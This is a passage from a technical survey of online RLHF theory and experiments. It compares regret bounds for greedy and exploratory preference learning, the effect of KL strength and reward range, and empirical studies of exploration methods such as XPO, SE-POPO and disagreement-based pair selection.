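The last column uses the shortcut from the previous section, which reduces the exponential factor to e^η. Replacing T by the exact cap changes each count by roughly a factor of two. The number of candidate functions matters much less than η does. With only two candidates, the first entry would still be about 870,000. The 1.4 million new comparisons that the Llama 2 developers collected would be just enough at η = 1 and far too few at η = 5.

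A better proof can shrink the exponents in such bounds. For general preferences, the full bound of Wu and colleagues has a term of order η³·e^(9η), while Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order η·e^(3η) for the same algorithm. At η = 5, e^(9η) is about 3 × 10¹⁹ and e^(3η) is about 3 million.

### An exponential cost that no proof can remove

For greedy learners, some exponential growth in η is unavoidable. Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and adds no bonus, on a problem with no prompts and only two responses. For any KL coefficient below (log 2)/8 ≈ 0.087 (η above 11.5), there is a reference policy for which, with at least some constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·e^(η/8) rounds has a shortfall of at least 1/8.

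This horizon is two rounds at the smallest η allowed, and about 260 rounds at η = 50, 134,000 at η = 100 and 36 billion at η = 200.

A simple example shows where the exponential comes from. Let the better response have reward 1 and the other reward 0, and let the reference policy give the better one with probability e^(−cη) for some c between 0 and 1. Until the better response appears, people only compare the worse response with itself, so the labels carry no information. If the learner stays at the reference policy in the meantime, it draws e^(cη) responses in ½·e^(cη) rounds, and the chance that none is the better one is about 1/e, or 37%. The optimal policy gives the better response most of the time, because the reward raises its odds by a factor of e^η, which outweighs its rarity. The learner's shortfall is about 1 − c in each of these rounds.

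With c = 1/8, the example has the same horizon as the theorem and a shortfall of 7/8. With c = 7/8, the shortfall is at least 1/8, and the horizon grows to ½·e^(7η/8), which is about 3,200 rounds at η = 10. Drawing the second response from the reference policy π_ref, as Wu and colleagues do, makes no difference, because the learner's policy is π_ref until the better response appears.

This is compatible with logarithmic regret for greedy sampling. The logarithmic bound holds for every T, but it is far larger than T while the learner is failing. Regret can grow linearly for a time exponential in η and then level off at a total that is also exponential in η. A factor of e^(2η) may be too pessimistic, but the example suggests that no proof covering every reference policy can bring the exponent much below η.

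At η = 10 and c = 7/8, an optimistic learner samples the unseen response 78% of the time, so it escapes within a few rounds. The guarantee for XPO reflects this, because with two responses the coverability coefficient is at most 2 for any reference policy.

The example requires a good response that is exponentially rare under the reference policy. With an even reference policy as the second sampler, half of all comparisons are informative at any η. A bound that depends on the reference policy only through η is the same in both cases, but for a language model the difference between them determines whether greedy sampling is enough.

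### Exploring with the second response only

A learner can avoid the exponential factor without changing the policy whose regret is measured. In Wang and colleagues' BT-UCB variant, the learner draws the first response from the greedy Gibbs policy, then picks as the second the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

Their proof never compares two policies' probabilities. At a given prompt, let D be the difference between the largest and the smallest reward error over all responses. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds the shortfall by (η/8)·D². The error of the first response lies somewhere between the two extremes, so it is at least D/2 away from one of them. Some second response therefore has a gap error of at least D/2, and

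J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ (η/2)·E[the largest squared gap error over all second responses],

where the expectation is over prompts and first responses. The uncertainty U bounds each gap error, the learner picks the pair with the largest U, and the eluder dimension limits the sum of U² over the run. The result is a bound of order η·d·log(NT/δ).

In the two-response example, BT-UCB would select the unseen response whenever the first response is the common one, starting in the first round. The poor second responses it shows people add nothing to regret as defined here. For a language model, however, finding the most uncertain response would require searching all possible texts.

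### Three regimes

For a learner that explores uncertain responses, Wang and colleagues also prove a bound of order √(d·T) that does not depend on η. Ignoring constants and shared logarithms, there are then three bounds to compare:

- η·e^(2η)·log T for greedy sampling,
- η·d for deliberate exploration,
- √(d·T) for deliberate exploration when the penalty is negligible.

The greedy bound is sharpest while e^(2η)·log T is below d. Beyond that point, the second bound is sharpest until η reaches about √(T/d), and the third is sharpest for larger η. The KL penalty is then so weak that the problem resembles an ordinary contextual bandit, with its usual √T rate.

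For linear rewards with ten features and a million comparisons, d is at most about 230. The greedy bound is then the best of the three for η below 1.4, the logarithmic exploration bound for η between 1.4 and 66, and the √T bound above 66. Each round adds at most 1 to the eluder dimension, so d cannot exceed T. A richer class of reward functions can therefore raise the first boundary to at most η = 5.6 here. With the factor e^η in place of e^(2η), this limit would be 11.2.

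These comparisons are between upper bounds, so a learner with the larger bound may still have the smaller regret. The boundaries show where one guarantee becomes stronger than another. We need lower bounds to know the minimum regret that any learner must have.

### What every learner must lose

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for the simplest case, with K separate responses, no prompts and noisy numerical rewards. The paper studies an algorithm that gives a response seen n times a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/n). For η up to √(T/K), the algorithm's regret is at most of order η·K·(log T)², and every algorithm has regret of at least order η·K·log(T/(η²K)) on some problem. For larger η, the upper bound is of order √(KT·log T) and the lower bound is of order √(KT), in both cases up to logarithms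 of K.

The lower bound for small η comes from a family of problems in which many rewards are slightly uncertain at once:

1. The reference policy is uniform. Half of the responses have reward ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, and the other half have reward ½.
2. After t rounds, a typical response has about t/K observations, so its reward is known to within about √(K/t). If Δ has this size, the learner cannot reliably tell ½ + Δ from ½ − Δ for a constant share of the responses.
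3. If η·Δ is small, every good policy stays near the uniform one, and each mistake costs on the order of η·Δ²/K.
4. With on the order of K mistakes, the round costs about η·Δ², or η·K/t. Summing over t gives η·K·log T.

In this sketch the right Δ changes with t, but the rewards in a real problem are fixed. The full proof therefore uses rewards drawn uniformly from a fixed interval, which makes them hard to tell apart at every t.

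The sum in the fourth step starts at t ≈ η²K because η·Δ is not small before then. When η exceeds √(T/K), the whole run falls within this early stage. The policy then concentrates on whichever response looks best, and a mistake adds regret on the order of Δ instead of Δ². With Δ ≈ √(K/T), the regret over T rounds is about √(KT).

In this setting, the linear growth with η and the subsequent return to √T at large η are both properties of the problem. The bonus algorithm avoids an exponential dependence on η, which a greedy learner incurs by not exploring when the reference policy is bad enough.

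A simulation with four responses and a million rounds agrees with the theory. The rewards are Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, and for each η the researchers take the highest regret over many values of Δ. Without a KL penalty, this regret grows like √T. With η between 5 and the boundary √(T/K) = 500, its growth slows over time, and it slows more for smaller η. The simulation includes no greedy learner.

### Greedy sampling and a bonus side by side

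Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with the bonus algorithm of Zhao and colleagues in experiments with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. The learners observe numerical rewards, not comparisons. Each run lasts 5,000 rounds, and results are averaged over ten random seeds for each of ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. For small and moderate η, greedy sampling has substantially lower regret. As η grows, the greedy learner can stay concentrated on poor responses, and the bonus algorithm eventually does better.

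The order of events matches the theory, but the theory poorly estimates where the change occurs. With nine prompt-response pairs and 5,000 rounds, the eluder dimension is at most about 71, so the greedy bound stops being sharper at η ≈ 1.1. On a grid that extends to 2,000, "moderate" values of η are presumably well above 1.1.

The size of the bonus may explain part of the greedy learner's lead. With δ = 0.05, the theorem sets the width β of the bonus to √(16·log(2NT/δ)), or about 15. If the learner observes each of the nine pairs equally often, the bonus on a pair can still reach 0.63 after 5,000 rounds, when the learner already knows that pair's reward to within a few hundredths. Such bonuses keep pulling the policy towards responses the learner has seen less often. A smaller bonus might do better at every η, though without the guarantee.

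### When one response nearly always wins

The calculations so far assume rewards between 0 and 1. A wider range introduces a second exponential into the bounds. It comes from the logistic function σ in the Bradley-Terry model and does not depend on η.

The slope of σ at a reward gap z is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), and its reciprocal is e^z + 2 + e^(−z). The slope is the rate at which the win probability changes with the gap, and it is also the variance of a single label. After n labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is therefore about 1/√(n·slope).

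| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

When two responses differ in reward by 10, nearly every preference label favours the higher-reward one. The same is true at gaps of 9 or 11, so labels are little help in estimating the exact gap. The proofs convert errors in preference probability into errors in reward by dividing by the smallest slope of preference probability as a function of the reward gap. For gaps of at most 1, this multiplies the error bound by about 5, so the factor has appeared only as a constant so far. For a reward range of R_max, the factor grows like e^(R_max).

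In the guarantee for XPO, the shortfall is proportional to e^(2R_max)/√T, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows as e^(4R_max). Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees have it. Ordinary questions can produce large ranges, because when a question has a single correct answer, people may prefer it to a wrong one almost every time.

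### Choosing a better opponent

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exponential dependence on R_max is avoidable. It arises from comparing good responses with bad ones. Suppose two responses have rewards 9 and 10, and a typical response from the reference policy has reward 0. The first beats the reference response 99.988% of the time, and the second beats it 99.995% of the time. People would have to compare each with the reference response about 111,000 times for the difference to reach two standard errors. If they compare the two responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

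The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues always draws the second response from π_ref. Its proof relies on the randomness of this draw, but if rewards vary widely, the resulting labels provide little information about which of two good responses is better.

The method of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent from time to time:

1. The first opponent, or sampler, is the reference policy.
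2. For T rounds, the learner compares one response from its current policy with one from the sampler. It refits after each round by maximising the log-likelihood plus a bonus.
3. The bonus is the current policy's predicted win rate against the sampler. XPO and related methods use a predicted reward or value instead.
4. At the end of the T rounds, a random choice among the policies produced so far becomes the next sampler.
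5. The learner repeats this for about R_max intervals and returns the result of the last one.

Within an interval, the theory bounds the loss in win rate against the sampler. This needs no division by the slope, because win rates are what the labels measure. A lemma then converts win rates into rewards. Let a⋆ be the best response, a the learner's response and b the sampler's. If a is at most 1 better than b in reward, then

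R⋆(a⋆) − R⋆(a) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(a⋆ beats b) − P(a beats b)].

A factor of order R_max is enough. If a⋆ is more than 2 better than b, its win rate is at least σ(2) − σ(1) = 0.15 above that of a, while the rewards of a⋆ and a differ by at most R_max. If a⋆ is at most 2 better than b, the slope of σ is at least 0.105 unless a is much worse than b, in which case the win rates again differ by a large amount.

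The lemma's condition fails when the sampler is poor, as the reference policy may be at the start. In that case, the best response almost always beats the sampler. A policy with nearly the same win rate therefore also beats the sampler clearly more than half the time, so its reward is higher than the sampler's by at least a constant. About R_max such improvements are enough to reach a sampler that satisfies the condition.

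The resulting guarantee needs on the order of d·R_max⁷·log(N/δ)/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where d here is the number of features. At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000 and e^(4R_max) is about 490 million. At R_max = 10, they are 10 million and about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The main version of the theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though an extension covers more general classes. The theorem bounds the shortfall in reward alone and requires the KL coefficient to shrink faster than 1/√T, so η grows with the length of the run. SE-POPO therefore removes the exponential dependence on the reward range, but only at the slow rate of 1/ε². The theorem does not show that a learner can combine a wide reward range with the fast rate of KL-regularised regret.

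### From a KL coefficient to η

A developer who sets the KL coefficient to 0.1 might conclude that η is 10. In the formulas for rewards between 0 and 1, this is correct only if the reward scores span a range of 1. Suppose they span a range of B, and let c be the coefficient. Dividing the whole objective by B leaves the best policy unchanged:

(E[R] − c·KL)/B = E[R/B] − (c/B)·KL.

The rewards now span a range of 1, and the KL strength is η = B/c, where B is the original reward range and c is the KL coefficient. With scores that span a range of 5, a coefficient of 0.1 gives η = 50, and the coefficients of 0.01 to 0.02 that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT would give η between 250 and 500.

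Rescaling the rewards does not make the labels more informative. People still choose according to the original reward gaps, so the preference probability becomes σ(B·(difference in rescaled reward)), which is as flat as before at the largest gaps. To apply the bounds to a real run, we need both B/c, which limits how far the policy can move, and B, which determines how informative a label can be. If the optimiser multiplies the fitted scores by a constant, B/c changes but B does not.

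The range B is hard to measure because it includes the worst text the model could write. But the ratio lemma implies that a Gibbs policy's KL divergence is at most B/c, so the trained policy's divergence gives a lower limit for B/c. If the models with divergences above 25 that Xiong and colleagues cite were close to Gibbs policies for their reward scores, their rescaled η was at least 25. The factor e^(2η) is then at least 5 × 10²¹, and the smaller factor e^η is at least 7 × 10¹⁰, so the greedy bound is uninformative for any number of labels people could provide. The exploration bound grows only in proportion to η, but it also contains the reward model's eluder dimension, which is unknown.

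## Whether deliberate exploration saves labels in language models

The bounds do not settle whether deliberate exploration saves labels at realistic KL strengths, so only experiments can show whether it does. A fair test compares an exploring learner with a passive one that also collects fresh labels but relies on the randomness of its own policy to vary the responses. A comparison with a learner trained on a fixed dataset would not isolate the effect of exploration, because fresh labels can help even without it.

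### Bonuses in the DPO loss

Researchers tested XPO, COPO and SE-POPO, the three exploratory variants of DPO from earlier sections, against a baseline of online DPO, which is the same procedure without the bonus. Each test ran for three rounds. For XPO, Xie and colleagues collected one comparison for each of 20,000 prompts per round. For COPO, Bai and colleagues split 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset across the rounds. Their judge ranked each new response against two older ones, and they trained on the best and worst of the three. For SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues also used UltraFeedback prompts, but took both responses in each comparison from the current model.

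The table shows each method's gain over online DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points. On this benchmark, a language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the score corrects for answer length.

| Study and method | Starting model | Source of labels | Gain after round 1 | Gain after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 8B preference model | −1.1 | +2.0 |
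| Bai and colleagues, COPO | Zephyr-7B | 0.4B ranking model | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| Bai and colleagues, COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.4B ranking model | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 8B reward model | – | +4.0 |

All the final gains are positive but small. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's gain. Tuning probably explains part of the remaining gains. Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weight by its results on AlpacaEval, while online DPO has no bonus weight. When the reward model that supplied the training labels scored responses to held-out prompts, the win rates were 72.4% for online DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. COPO's result on Llama-3 is the best of three bonus weights, and the other two beat online DPO by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

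COPO's first-round gains cannot come from better data, because in round 1 every method collects responses from the same starting model, and the bonus cannot affect which responses people or judges see until round 2. Yet COPO's lead over online DPO was larger after the first round than after the third. If that lead is not noise, the bonus must have helped by changing how the model trains on a given set of labels. XPO fell behind at first and pulled ahead later, as one would expect from exploration, but the margins are within the variation between seeds.

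Neither XPO nor SE-POPO matched online DPO's three-round score after two rounds, as they would have if exploration saved a third of the labels. XPO scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval after two rounds, while online DPO scored 27.3 after three. On AlpacaEval prompts scored by the training judge, SE-POPO had a win rate of 89.1% after two rounds, while online DPO had 91.3% after three. Xie and colleagues do report that XPO performs comparably to an earlier model whose developers generated four times as many responses, but online DPO without an exploration bonus also beat that model on one of the two chat benchmarks.

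The passive baseline, online DPO, did much better here than in the worst-case examples of the previous section. Chen and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.1, and the average reward of their online DPO model rose from −6.0 after the first round to about 0 after the third, so the reward range was at least 6 and the rescaled η at least 60. At that KL strength, a passive learner can fail for a very large number of rounds if good responses are rare enough, but online DPO improved in every round. The starting model presumably gave good responses often enough for ordinary sampling to find them. Chen and colleagues also used each round's model as the reference for the next, which let the policy move further from the starting model.

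They also tested the greedy theorem's sampling rule, in which the second response comes from the starting model. After three rounds, online DPO with this rule beat the starting model 89.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% when both responses came from the current model. The difference is small but fits their argument that labels are uninformative when one of the responses comes from a weak model.

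*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEPO, a more recent method that measures uncertainty on the difference between two responses' features. This avoids the mismatch in COPO, which measures uncertainty on single responses. The paper reports consistent gains over strong baselines, but it is unclear whether these come from exploration. The practical version of DEPO adds an uncertainty bonus to a policy-dependent term inside a logistic function. Since the bonus does not depend on the policy, it affects training only through the slope of that function. When the policy term is zero, the slope is 0.25 without a bonus and 0.105 with a bonus of 2, so greater uncertainty weakens the policy update.

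### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The strongest evidence for exploration comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the comparisons in place of people, by scoring both responses and sampling a preference from the resulting Bradley-Terry probability.

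Their method updates everything in small steps:

1. The learner takes 64 prompts and samples 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each prompt, it picks the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain according to its reward model.
3. The simulator labels the 64 pairs.
4. The learner adjusts the reward model with these labels only, starting from its current weights.
5. It then adjusts the policy, using the updated reward model to score responses.

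In the fifth step, the learner trains on the labelled pairs and, for each prompt, on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It repeats the latter on another 64 prompts without asking for labels.

To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks to the reward model. Each is the sum of a fixed random part and a part trained on the labels. The networks' predictions differ at first and converge where the labels constrain them. For every pair among the 16 responses, the learner computes the win probability under each network, then selects the pair whose probabilities vary most across the networks. The networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

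Measuring disagreement in win probability rather than in reward avoids pairs in which one response is clearly better. If two networks estimate the reward gap at 5 and 7, their win probabilities differ by only 0.006. If they estimate it at −1 and 1, the probabilities differ by 0.46, so a label gives much more evidence about which network is right. In one example, the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about water intake. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

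In this method, the 100 networks only select which responses to compare. A separate point estimate of the reward, trained without regard to uncertainty and given no optimistic bonus, guides the policy. Wang and colleagues' BT-UCB separates data collection from the policy in a similar way. The result of Asghari and colleagues therefore supports measuring uncertainty when collecting data, but it is also consistent with using the plain estimate for the policy itself.

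### The nudge

When the learner adjusts the policy, it multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a reinforcement signal. For a response a¹ paired with a², the signal is

p̂(a¹ beats a²) − ½ + ε,

where p̂ is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. A KL penalty also holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights.

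Without the nudge, the signals for the two responses in a pair cancel. If the predicted win probability is 0.6, one response gets +0.1 and the other −0.1. With an illustrative ε = 0.02, they get +0.12 and −0.08, so the update tends to raise the probability of responses the learner has sampled.

Asghari and colleagues found that, without the nudge, the model improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and saving an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

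### Separating exploration from online training

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, then trains once.
- Periodic RLHF collects new responses and retrains from the starting model after every 25,600 labels.
- Online RLHF follows the incremental steps above but picks two of the 16 responses at random.
- Information-directed exploration is the full method, with pairs chosen by disagreement.

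With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method reached a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match. This tenfold saving combines the effects of exploration, online training, the nudge (which offline RLHF lacked) and additional policy training. Offline RLHF trains on one pair per prompt, in both orders, while the online methods train on several pairs for each label they collect.

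The online procedure is the passive baseline that isolates the effect of exploration, because it shares the full method's updates, nudge and number of candidate responses. The reward model's final layers differ, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex layers alone did not help the other procedures, so any remaining difference should come from choosing pairs by disagreement. They describe the gains from online learning and from exploration as both large, but their tenfold figure does not measure how many labels exploration alone saves.

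Another ablation replaced the online method's reward model with direct updates to the policy, as in online DPO. The resulting method did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF with a reward model. If this holds more generally, the gains in the DPO experiments may be small partly because DPO makes poor use of the labels.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match, with a million labels, what offline RLHF achieves with a billion. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fit the curve

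w(n) = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method after n labels, with a and b chosen separately for each.

Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of labels offline RLHF needs grows as a power of the number the full method uses. That power must be about 2.2 for offline RLHF to need 200,000 labels when the full method uses 20,000, and a billion when it uses a million. If the power were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment and assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%.

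### A null result

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares active and random selection of pairs in online DPO. The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters, and 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Both methods had the same labelling budget, and the judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate. With a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters and a strong reward model as judge, both methods won between 50% and 60% of comparisons, with no significant difference between them. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training.

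The one clear benefit of active selection was stability. On the harmlessness task with a safety-specific judge, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

This result conflicts less with that of Asghari and colleagues than the titles suggest, because the two teams selected pairs by different criteria. Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most random, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. Neither quantity measures how much uncertainty remains given the data. A policy can remain random after many labels because several answers are equally good. And if the estimated gap is large and roughly correct, the label is almost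 certain before it is collected. Asghari and colleagues' criterion would usually exclude such a pair unless the networks predicted different winners.

The null result is therefore good evidence against this selection rule, but Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other. They suggest that a well-pretrained model's responses are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative. That is consistent with online DPO's strong results in the earlier experiments, but it does not explain why disagreement helped on a larger and more varied set of prompts.

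### Simulated labels and final win rates

None of these experiments collected new labels from people. A simulator such as that of Asghari and colleagues follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and uses a fixed reward function, so disagreement among the networks reflects missing data about that function. This is the easiest case for exploration. People may not follow the model, and their standards may change. They might also disagree with one another about some of the selected pairs, and more labels would not settle those.

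Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulator for training and evaluation and reported only win rates, so their results cannot show whether people would prefer the final model by a similar margin or whether it lost other abilities. Oh and colleagues saw such losses with their weakest judge, where accuracy fell by more than ten points despite win rates above 90%.

These comparisons also did not measure cumulative regret. The DPO studies scored the model after each of a few rounds. Asghari and colleagues came closer by plotting win rate against the number of labels, but they evaluated a policy that always takes the most likely next token. They collected responses for labelling from a more random policy, which chose among the five most likely tokens. Such a win rate leaves out the KL penalty and the quality of the responses generated during data collection, so a method could save labels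 and still have higher regret.

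## Which shortfall the regret should count

Asghari and colleagues measure win rates for different policies from those scored in the regret theorems, and choices like this can reverse the ranking of two learners. KL-regularised regret, the measure used so far, penalises any departure from the optimal policy's probabilities. Some other measures count only the response that the fitted reward ranks first, while others count both responses in each comparison. When preferences do not come from a reward, the shortfall has to be defined by comparing policies head to head.

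### Counting only the top-ranked response

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, and then only the pick matters. For this use Kang proposes temperature-zero regret. Let â(x) be the response that the fitted reward ranks highest among all those the reference policy can produce, and let a⋆(x) be the one that the true reward ranks highest. The shortfall of a round is

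E[R⋆(x, a⋆(x)) − R⋆(x, â(x))],

with no KL term. The name refers to the Gibbs policy, in which 1/η acts as a temperature. As it falls to zero, the policy always gives the top-ranked response. The learner still collects comparisons by sampling at its usual η, so only the scoring changes.

In the two-response example with η = 1 and a true gap of 0.5, the temperature-zero shortfall is zero for any positive estimate of the gap, even an estimate of 1, which has a KL-regularised shortfall of 0.026. Moving the estimate from 0.01 to −0.01 raises the temperature-zero shortfall from 0 to 0.5, but raises the KL-regularised shortfall only from 0.030 to 0.032.

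Now suppose every comparison shows both responses. After 100 labels the expected shortfalls are similar, about 0.005 with the KL term and 0.003 at temperature zero, because the worse response has won most of the labels in only 0.7% of runs. After 1,000 labels they are 0.0005 and about 10⁻¹⁵. The KL-regularised regret keeps growing by about 1.15 for each tenfold increase in labels, while the temperature-zero regret totals about 4 over an infinite run.

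The remaining KL-regularised regret comes from error in the learner's probabilities, not from the use of a random policy, because the optimal policy is itself random and has zero regret. Kang (2026) attributes this regret to randomness in a footnote to *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, but Kang's analysis of greedy methods now correctly distinguishes identifying the best response from recovering the whole policy.

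### Why the total can stay bounded

Kang proves that the greedy learner's expected temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed number however long the run. Besides realisability and exact fitting, the proof needs two conditions on the reward class:

- The class is compact, which implies that finitely many functions approximate all its members to any given accuracy. Rewards must also vary continuously with the response.
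- There is a margin Δ > 0 such that, for every function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response has a reward at least Δ above all others.

The argument then takes five steps:

1. If two functions in the class differ by less than Δ/2 on every response, they have the same top response, because so small a change cannot close the margin. Finitely many groups of such similar functions cover the class, so it contains only finitely many rules for picking a response.
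2. Any two different rules disagree on some positive share of prompts. Let s be the smallest such share. Each disagreement loses at least Δ, so the shortfall is either zero or at least s·Δ.
3. A function with a positive shortfall must give wrong preference probabilities for some pairs that π_ref produces. By compactness, its expected log-loss on such pairs exceeds that of the true function by at least some γ₀ > 0.
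4. Let B be the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average at each prompt. A Gibbs policy gives each response at least e^(−2ηB) times as often as π_ref does, so on pairs from the learner's own policies the excess loss is still at least γ = e^(−4ηB)·γ₀.
5. The probability that a function with a positive shortfall fits the first t comparisons best is at most 2N·e^(−ct). Here N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class, and c is proportional to γ².

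These probabilities fall exponentially, so their sum over all rounds is finite. With a fixed dataset from π_ref, the fourth step is unnecessary. The expected shortfall after n comparisons is at most a constant times e^(−c₀n) for some c₀ > 0, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε.

The bound does not depend on T, but it grows like e^(8ηB) because c contains γ². For a class of two reward functions, with gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, Kang's formula at η = 1 bounds the total regret at about 430,000. The actual expected total is about 9.

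KL-regularised regret also stays bounded in this small class, because the learner's policy is exactly optimal once it has ruled out the wrong function. The difference between the constant and log T bounds therefore comes partly from the type of theorem. Kang fixes a class and lets T grow, with constants that depend on how easily the class's members can be told apart. The logarithmic bounds of Wu et al. and Wang et al. hold for every class of a given size.

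Kang's simulation reuses the six-response setting of Wu and colleagues. In 50 runs of 200 rounds at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, the one-round shortfall had fallen close to zero before round 100 and the total levelled off. With fixed datasets of 100 to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average shortfall better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a log scale). However, the exponential curve had two free parameters and the 1/n curve had one.

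The test problem was also favourable. Kang generated random problems until one had a margin of at least 0.2 at all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 attempts. The average margin in that problem was 1.9, at which people prefer the best response to the runner-up 87% of the time.

### Near-ties in open-ended text

If the margin condition rarely holds for six random responses, it is unlikely to hold for the set of all texts a language model can write. Changing a comma or replacing a word with a synonym in the best answer usually gives another that is about as good.

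Kang defends the condition by arguing that people cannot reliably perceive tiny differences in reward, so the theory may ignore them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* supports this by citing low agreement among annotators, and treats collapsing imperceptible differences as a natural convention. Exact ties also violate the condition, so equally good responses would have to be merged. Merging works only if the resulting groups are clearly separated. Suppose a chain of small edits leads from an answer with reward 1 to one with reward 0 in steps of 0.01. People prefer each version to the next 50.25% of the time, yet they prefer the first to the last 73% of the time. Any boundary between groups separates neighbours that differ by only 0.01.

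The condition is even harder to meet for the reward class, because it applies to every function that the learner might fit. If the weights of a linear or neural reward model can take any values within fixed limits, a gradual change between two settings that favour different responses passes through a tie. A class of such models can satisfy the margin condition only if all its functions pick the same response at almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the class in the simulation violates the condition, since it includes the function that gives every response the same reward.

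Without a margin, temperature-zero regret can grow faster than KL-regularised regret. With two responses in every comparison and a small gap between them, temperature-zero regret totals about 2 divided by the gap over an infinite run, so no single bound covers all gaps. For a gap of 0.02, it is about 52 after 10,000 labels, while the KL-regularised regret at η = 1 is below 5. If the gap is as small as 1/√T, the learner cannot reliably tell the responses apart during the run, and its temperature-zero regret is of order √T. Near-ties are a bigger problem for the claim of bounded regret than for the practice of picking the top answer, because the average loss with a gap of 0.02 is only 0.005 per round, which a developer may not mind.

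Different tastes among users add another requirement. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* studies rewards that combine shared features with separate weights for each user, where the learner must discover the features. Under the same margin condition, regret stays bounded if the users' weights are varied enough to reveal every feature error that could change some user's best response. Otherwise, every learner in a broad class has at least logarithmic regret.

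Temperature-zero regret also assumes that someone can find the top-ranked response among all possible texts. In practice, a developer samples n answers and picks the one with the highest score, and this will usually miss a response that the model gives once in a billion samples. If the developer releases the sampling policy, users also receive responses other than the top-ranked one, so KL-regularised regret is the more relevant measure.

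### The loss from the second response

KL-regularised regret, as defined in the first section, leaves out the second response in each comparison. The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues always draws that response from π_ref, which stays fixed. In the two-response example with a gap of 0.5, the uncounted loss over a million comparisons is 31,000 at η = 1 and 181,000 at η = 10, however good the main policy becomes. Regret that counts both responses therefore grows linearly with the number of comparisons.

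Other designs differ on this point:

- BT-UCB, the exploring variant of Wang and colleagues, picks the second response for its uncertainty. It continues to do so when little uncertainty remains, so it may never stop showing people poor responses.
- The second policy of Xiong and colleagues may move away from the main one only as far as the remaining uncertainty justifies, so its loss shrinks as data accumulate.
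- Li and Yan draw the second response from the previous round's policy, so counting it roughly doubles the regret.
- Kang draws both responses from the current policy, which exactly doubles the KL-regularised regret.

Kang's sampling rule still has logarithmic regret when both responses count towards it. Drawing the second response from π_ref can make the labels more informative at large η, but it also shows people weaker answers.

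Whether the loss from the second response matters depends on who sees it. If paid labellers compare the responses outside the product, a poor second response harms no user. If users of a chat service see both responses, the loss from the second matters as much as the loss from the first, but it occurs only in conversations that include a comparison. If 1% of conversations do, a second response from π_ref adds an average loss of about 0.0003 per conversation at η = 1, so the quality of the main policy matters far more.

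Two learners that never correct their estimates show how much the choice of measure can matter. Both have η = 1 and an even reference policy, and the table gives regret after 1,000 rounds:

| True gap | Estimated gap | KL-regularised regret | Same, plus second response from π_ref | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 26 | 57 | 0 |
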